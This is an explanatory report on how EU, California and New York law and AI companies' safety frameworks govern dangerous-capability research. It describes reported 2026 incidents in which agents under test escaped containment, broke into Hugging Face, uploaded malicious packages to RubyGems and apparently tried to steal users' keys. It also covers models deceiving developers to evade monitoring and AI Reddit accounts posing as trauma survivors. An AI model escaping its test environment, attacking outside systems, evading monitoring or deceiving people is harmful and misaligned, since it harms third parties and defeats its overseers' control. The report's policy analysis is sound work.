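In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The disclosures gave the Commission its first chance to find out how far the research exemptions extend.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it first used them later that month to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents,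 but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's opposing view that duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement.

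A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

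Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) is the plainer one, because the article excludes "any" testing before a model goes on the market. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either, because it concerns trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack outsiders. The Commission's best textual argument rests on another provision, which requires a company to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. A company can learn this before training ends, so lawmakers meant at least one duty to apply before release. Pistillo draws a related distinction between whether the Act covers a model that stays inside a company and what a provider must do before releasing a model that it will later sell.

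Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports another possible route, citing people familiar with the matter who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the offence would be failing to prepare adequately for a foreseeable escape, and the Commission would not have to show that the company put the agent into service. It would still have to explain why the duty to assess risk applied to research that Article 2(8) excludes.

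An earlier incident raises the question of what companies must report. On May 11, 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public software library. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 files. Nobody outside OpenAI publicly linked the company to the uploads until September 11, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the packages to its agents and concluded that the agents had also tried to steal users' access keys. OpenAI confirmed that its systems had used the site but said they were seeking internet access for "harmless tasks" (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). The company said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

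A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems, although it had reported the Hugging Face break-in. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that the threshold for "serious" is not entirely clear. OpenAI may be reading the term narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The definition mostly concerns death, injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that leaves malicious files on a software library may cause none of these harms and still reveal that a company's tests are badly contained.

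On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. It can fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a restriction by saying it had switched to a different model. Pandit suggested that regulators instead specify preventive measures, such as cutting off internet access until a company fixes the problem. That would do more to make dangerous tests safer than withdrawing a product months later, but it would require the AI Office to intervene in the phase where its authority is weakest.

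### Could a persuasion experiment break the ban on manipulation?

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One prohibition covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Such a system is illegal if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies to using a system as well as selling it, so a university can violate it.

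Both research exemptions apply to Article 5, as they do to the rest of the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices say that developers are free to experiment with techniques that might count as manipulative in a consumer product. A team that trains a persuasive model solely for research and tests it on volunteers in a controlled setting is therefore fairly safe from the prohibition. A team that prompts a commercial chatbot to be persuasive has to consider whether the prohibition applies, because the chatbot's developer did not make it solely for research.

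Most such studies would probably still comply with the Act, because persuasion by argument is not manipulation under it, and a changed opinion about a tax or a railway is rarely a significant harm. False claims are less clearly lawful, and they were common in the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues recorded in the UK. If someone repeated that study in the EU, a regulator might call such claims deception, especially if the team knew that a technique produced more of them and kept using it. Telling participants afterwards which claims were false reduces the likely harm and therefore the legal risk.

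Field experiments are much riskier. Researchers who release a persuasive chatbot among people who do not know about the study lose the development-phase exemption, and approval for a real-world test does not lift the Article 5 ban. Since August 2026 the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, which makes it hard to hide the chatbot's nature. Political topics add a complication, because the Act classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the main duties for such systems until December 2027, but a team planning a study of several years should allow for them.

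### What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York's legislature originally wanted to cover companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, but the amended act uses a revenue threshold, as California's does.

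| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Annual revenue, for the main duties | More than $500 million | Same |
| Use inside the company | Published framework must address catastrophic risk from it | Same approach |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt when doing academic research |
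| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and a developer must have used that much itself, so a university that fine-tunes another organisation's model does not become a frontier developer, however dangerous the result. Universities do not train models on that scale at present, so New York's academic exemption makes little difference. It would matter if a public research consortium did, because large universities easily exceed $500 million in revenue.

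The states are clearer than the EU on internal use. As Pistillo points out, SB 53 requires large developers to explain in a framework how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any such assessment, but they don't have to describe individual experiments. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also result from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Mass persuasion is not on this list, so a company could train an extremely persuasive model without having to mention persuasion in its framework.

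Under SB 53, giving an outside team access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so the company does not first have to publish the report required for a new release. The law also bars companies from retaliating against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

SB 53 also makes an allowance for tests of deception. A developer must report an incident if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but only if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that clause, a company that built a deceptive model to test its detectors might have to report the result as an incident. The state would receive many reports of behaviour that researchers had produced on purpose, and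 companies would have a reason not to look for deception.

The exception covers only tests "designed" to elicit deception, so it should not apply if a team is testing hacking ability and the model unexpectedly disables the monitoring software. A company could try to avoid reporting by describing every evaluation as a search for all kinds of misbehaviour. A dated test plan that specifies what the team wanted to elicit would make that harder, and would also protect a team whose claim is honest.

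Other kinds of incident have high thresholds. In California, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at RubyGems would not qualify on that ground. These laws usually don't require researchers to disclose a failed test.

### Can a tester be prosecuted or sued?

An exemption from AI regulation does not exempt research from other laws. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with applicable EU law. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. AI companies could also face liability for defective products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a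 product left their control against their will. Gori asked whether that should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

In the UK it is illegal to create or possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones, so a developer that tests whether its model can produce them risks committing an offence if the model does. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests, and would give those testers a defence. Experts would help design conditions to keep the material secure and protect the staff who see it. The defence would not cover anyone without authorisation, including well-intentioned academics. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but said that such testing should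 be compulsory.

This defence is the clearest legal permission for a dangerous-capability evaluation, partly because the forbidden output is easy to define. A similar defence for biological or hacking tests would be harder to write, since in most cases no law forbids the output itself.

American testers have broader protection, though with more gaps. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers requested an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea, but the Librarian refused on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register found that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, including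 their power to suspend accounts, and that an exemption would not remove them. The Librarian renewed the existing exemption for good-faith security research, and the current exemptions run until October 2027.

The refusal restricts researchers less than it seems to, because prompting a chatbot doesn't usually involve bypassing an access control. But the Register's reasoning pointed to a more serious problem, which is that a company can cut off testers who break terms of service forbidding attempts to elicit dangerous output. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. The commitment would be voluntary, and each company could set its own conditions.

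Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy on computer crime, federal prosecutors are not to charge people for good-faith security research. The work must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, the researcher must take care to avoid harming anyone, and the results must be used mainly to make the product or its users safer. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge.

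The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security research covers a researcher who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards and tells the company. It is less certain to cover someone who measures how persuasive the chatbot is, since persuasiveness is not a security flaw in the usual sense. It also does not clearly protect a team whose agent unintentionally accessed a stranger's server, because the team was not trying to fix that server's security. Because it is only a charging policy, the department can change it without Congress, and it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. Written permission from the owner of every system that a test might touch gives much better protection.

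### Does anyone have to approve the study first?

None of these laws requires a researcher to get government approval before running a capability study in a laboratory. The EU comes closest by requiring approval for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but these take place outside the laboratory. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. California and New York require companies to disclose how they manage risk but let them decide which experiments to run. The US has a policy on dangerous biological research but no equivalent for AI, even for federally funded work.

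Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

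European officials are less convinced that they need new powers. A Commission spokesperson told reporters in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise, and that clearer rules and fines that deter violations would be better than banning research. His approach is reasonable for incidents that have already happened, but it does not give anyone the authority to stop a badly designed test before it starts.

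Amodei's plan would increase capability research by mandating outside testing, because evaluators would have to draw out dangerous abilities in every model the law covered. Its power to block training could also stop some of this research, depending on how lawmakers defined risky training. A definition based on computing power would cover the huge runs that produce new frontier models but miss malicious fine-tuning, which needs far less. A definition based on the danger of the intended result would cover malicious fine-tuning, including the fine-tuning OpenAI used to decide whether it could safely release gpt-oss. To preserve such studies, lawmakers would have to write another research exemption, and the dispute over Article 2(8) suggests that they should specify whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes.

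## How AI companies decide which capabilities to study and restrict

California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures but let them decide most of the content. Each company therefore chooses which abilities are dangerous enough to test for, which determines the capability studies it has to run, and records the decision in its frontier safety framework. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have revised their frameworks several times, and OpenAI has revised its framework once. The three companies currently disagree about how to treat persuasion and even hacking.

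### From a list of capabilities to a decision

A framework lists capabilities that could lead to severe harm and sets a threshold for each. Staff test new models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company has to add safeguards, and an internal body decides whether they are good enough for the model to go ahead.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities with which a model could lead to severe harm. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough that they could cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, to cover harm that would be significant but not severe.

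Before the first outside release of a new model, evaluators run "early warning" tests. They give the model tools and extra computing power, so the results reflect what other people could build with it. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, in case a model crosses that level before the next round of tests. If a model reaches the critical level, the team writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" then approves or refuses the release.

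OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also studies a second list of "research categories" without the same obligations.

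Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: one covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known types, and the other covers AI that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new types. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research, and none of the four is specifically for hacking.

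In February 2026 Anthropic also stopped promising specific safeguards for future thresholds. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

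| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Hacking | Tracked | Tracked | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | Exploratory level since September 2025 | No threshold for misuse |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

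All three companies define their thresholds in words, so a test score alone is rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed one. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and says it is difficult to put into practice.

### Why persuasion is on some lists and not others

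OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, in 2023, and dropped it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the company described the overall revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse after release. Persuasion fits the company's criteria poorly because propaganda is not new and its effects usually build up over months or years. According to Fortune (2025), some experts welcomed the revision's clearer risk categories and greater attention to threats such as models that copy themselves, while others were worried about the changes.

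Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach and announced a critical capability level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) argues that as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that nobody can misuse the technology to manipulate people.

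Google told Axios that it had built a new set of tests of manipulation that includes human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the design it published in March 2026, researchers first record each participant's attitudes. They then randomly assign participants to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, look for changes in behaviour and debrief everyone. This lets them measure separately how well a model manipulates people and how readily it does so without being told to.

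Google DeepMind still labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. It also recommends against costly security for such models, because the harm would develop slowly and society has ways to defend itself. OpenAI could accept that description of the danger, but the companies disagree about how to respond. Google DeepMind tests for the harm before release, while OpenAI monitors for it afterwards. Monitoring works best against campaigns run through a company's own service, where staff can see accounts and shut them down, and does little about models whose weights are public.

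Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the basic stability of global systems. It leaves other dangers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The policy covers manipulation only by recommending that developers gather evidence that their models do not tend to deceive or manipulate users. This recommendation concerns models that pursue their own ends, and the thresholds do not cover a propagandist who uses an obedient model.

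The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess if they sign the code to show compliance with the AI Act. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The stated concern is damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which can be serious even when it happens gradually.

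The European list has since led OpenAI to address persuasion again. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework includes harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI recommends system-wide safeguards and continuing monitoring in addition to checks before release. Its own framework and its legal one therefore treat persuasion differently, and whether OpenAI "tracks" it depends on which document a researcher consults.

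### Which studies are compulsory

A company has to test for the capabilities it tracks. Google DeepMind must assess a new frontier model for hacking, weapons and manipulation before its first full outside release. It can skip the full assessment for later versions that are not meaningfully more capable and for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Tests of other capabilities are optional under the framework, so someone inside the company has to want the study and find the budget for it. The framework sets no threshold at which the company must act on the results of these optional tests.

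Persuasion research is easier to justify as safety work if a decision depends on the result. At Google DeepMind, a bad result could delay a release or lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has no persuasion threshold, so a team there with the same result would have to identify another decision it could affect, such as a change to the usage policy. OpenAI is in between, because EU rules impose requirements that its own framework does not. University studies are more valuable where companies have no duty to study persuasion themselves, provided the university can get access to the models.

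Anthropic has the clearest approval process. Its experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve the report. Google DeepMind describes its governance in a single paragraph, without naming the people or committee who decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but the governance paragraph thin.

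### Do the frameworks govern experiments?

These decisions are mainly about models that a company wants to use or release. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Anthropic's has a procedure for approving an experiment in which a team trains a model to be as good as possible at helping with weapons, tests it and then deletes it.

Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Its framework also recommends a security level for model weights, so its teams would have to consider theft. The company considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by employees.

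For models that could speed up AI research, its safeguards also cover "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating research or building the company's own security systems. The stricter rule is reasonable because a model could sabotage its developer from inside, whereas a terrorist needs access to a model to get help from it. But this reasoning depends on dangerous models staying in the environments where researchers put them, and in the summer of 2026 models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of theirs.

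Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". This wording could cover a risky experiment, but it does not clearly require approval for one. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only by its employees poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. This requirement does not cover a model that a small team has trained to be persuasive or to help with biological weapons. It also allows Anthropic to start using a model before publishing the analysis.

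OpenAI has moved furthest towards regulating research itself, under pressure from events. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical threshold, but the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. This gap mattered little until a model came close to the threshold.

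On August 7, 2026, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and imposed its strictest security rules on all work involving Astra and all other cyber-related work, including tests. Many experiments had to wait until they met the new standard, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work.

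On the day it published this account, OpenAI told Axios that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

The nearest thing to an approval rule for experiments came at the end of September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

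1. The training team writes its safety argument, which covers how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the file. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
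4. Internal oversight bodies get access to the file, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and it treats a full safety case as a goal it has not yet reached. But the procedure is stronger than a single sign-off because one person has the job of finding weaknesses for a dissent report, and the veto prevents two reviewers from outvoting a third.

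The guidelines apply to "frontier" training runs, which may not include malicious fine-tuning of a smaller or older model. The safety argument concerns whether the team can carry out the run safely. Nobody has to explain why the knowledge is worth having, whereas American biologists must do so in a risk-benefit assessment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has the same emphasis on safe conduct. The company contains models in sealed test environments during research, checks and monitors their behaviour during internal use, and protects against misuse on release.

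A company that says "we follow our framework" may mean only that it will test the finished product, so a reviewer should not treat the statement as evidence that anyone has weighed whether to run a particular experiment. The reviewer can ask who approved the study, whether that person could have refused, and whether anyone was assigned to argue against it.

### Leaving the capability out

A company can also try not to build a dangerous capability. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test.

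Leaving hacking material out of the training data is unlikely to fully remove a model's ability to hack, because hacking also draws on general programming and problem-solving skills, which companies want to keep. It also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, who use similar tests and tools to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The decision to leave a capability out makes more sense for Moonshot than it would for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Moonshot made the weights public in November, so whatever protection the model has must be in the weights. But anyone with the weights can train the model further and may be able to put the missing knowledge back. Finding out how much effort this takes would require someone to try it, which is called malicious fine-tuning. Leaving a capability out therefore reduces what a company has to guard, but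 does not remove the need for capability research.

This approach would be harder to use against persuasion. Cyberattack material can be at least partly separated from the rest of the training data, but a model that can explain a policy clearly and supply relevant facts already has many of the skills needed to persuade people.

### The company as judge in its own case

The companies that write these frameworks also profit from the capabilities they cover. For example, a model that finds software flaws is dangerous, but it is also a product the company can sell. The same company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the safety case and can revise the rules if they become inconvenient. Most of the people who sign off, such as a chief executive or a head of research, are also responsible for the company's progress. None of this requires bad faith, because a researcher who wants to train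 a more capable model can sincerely believe that the study is needed for safety, and so can the manager who approves it.

Competition makes the problem worse. When Google DeepMind assesses a release, it may take into account that a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, so its own release adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, but if every company uses it, the least careful one lowers the standard for all the others. Anthropic sensibly requires its board and trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument, though both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

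Companies can also reorganise the staff who assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that its specialists in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It is undisputed that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking. This could bring reviewers closer to the work or make them less independent of it, and outsiders have few ways to find out which.

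The companies mainly reply that only they have the models and the expertise, which is partly true. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and inexperienced evaluators may fail to bring out everything it can do. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants, and calls its own efforts an experiment. Google DeepMind makes a narrower version of the argument, about automated AI research. It does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into such research than it does, so it uses its own rate of progress as evidence of what its models can do.

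Companies' access to their own models justifies having them run many of the tests. It is a much weaker reason for letting them alone judge the results, because they can give outsiders access too. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The arrangement undermines the claim that outsiders cannot do this work, though OpenAI chose the assessors and can decide whether to continue.

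Anthropic has published rules on who may review its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of organisation, and reviewers may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

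But Anthropic has to commission such a review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but they have no power to stop a model or an experiment. GovAI's criticism that the system relies largely on self-reporting therefore remains fair.

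Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is adequate. This would address the conflict of interest for finished models. To also cover dangerous experiments, they would need to see a proposal before the training run, when the company has the most reason to keep its plans secret.

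## What ethics boards, conferences and government institutes review

Universities, unlike most AI companies, have committees that review many research proposals before the work begins. But these committees exist to protect study participants and rarely consider how other people might later use the results. Some funders, conferences and government institutes review some of those later uses.

| Body | What triggers review | What it can refuse | What it leaves out |
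|---|---|---|---|
| US university board (IRB) | Human participants or identifiable private data | The study | Harm from later use of the findings |
| University of Zurich faculty committee | An application from the researchers | Nothing, because its opinions are advice | Misuse of the findings by others |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | An application to a participating grant programme | Release of the grant | Work with other funding |
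| Machine-learning conference | A reviewer's concern about a submitted paper | A place at the conference | The experiment, which is already over |
| AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | Access that a developer agrees to give | Nothing, because they advise | Studies that nobody shows them |

### Why an IRB protects participants and not society

American IRBs apply the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants. It covers research that federal agencies fund or carry out, and many universities extend it to all their studies. A study needs review if researchers interact with living people to collect information about them, or use private information that identifies them. The board can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and university officials cannot overrule a rejection.

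Before approving a study, the board must find that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the benefits, including the importance of the expected knowledge. But under section 46.111 of the regulation, boards should not count among the risks "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A good argument for this limit is that a committee that could reject a study because of how people might use its findings could also reject one because it disliked the politics.

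The rule lets an IRB consider the possible benefits of applying dual-use findings, but not the possible harms. If a team trains a persuasive chatbot, for example, the board can consider the team's claim that its findings will help governments resist propaganda, but not the risk that propagandists will use them. IRB approval is therefore evidence that a team treats its volunteers properly, but not that its safety justification is sound.

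Many capability studies never reach an ethics board because they have no human participants. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and tested it on benchmark questions. A private company that uses no federal money also falls outside the Common Rule, even when it experiments on people. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether more positive or negative content changed what they posted. A Cornell researcher worked on the study, but Cornell's board decided that the study did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment and collected the data.

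Boards can also decide that research on a community doesn't count as research on people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's board exempted the study because it examined how the community worked. In 2021 a leading Linux developer responded by banning contributions from the university. Studies of online forums often don't mention a board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data contained a term such as "institutional review board".

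### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team secretly ran AI-operated accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, justified the study as safety research by arguing that malicious actors could use language models to manipulate public opinion or interfere in elections. Earlier experiments had mostly tested paid volunteers who knew researchers were watching, so it was unclear how well AI persuasion worked in ordinary life.

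The system randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three methods. The first gave off-the-shelf models only the post. The second also gave them a profile of the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each post the system wrote 16 replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. The team said a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content.

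That check did not stop the accounts from inventing painful personal histories. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and another as a trauma counsellor. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The profiling prompt also falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

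#### What the team found

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public, they listed 13 accounts that were still active. Reddit had already removed others. The draft covers 1,061 posts, of which the team analysed 478 after discarding those that had since been deleted.

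| Method | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Post and profile of its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that its AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. However, the team discarded more than half the posts, which could bias the result if people were more likely to delete some kinds of discussion than others. A delta also records a public concession by someone who came to the forum to be challenged, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

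Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, had no measurable benefit. Comments that used a profile did about one percentage point better than those that did not, well within the margin of error.

#### What the committee had advised

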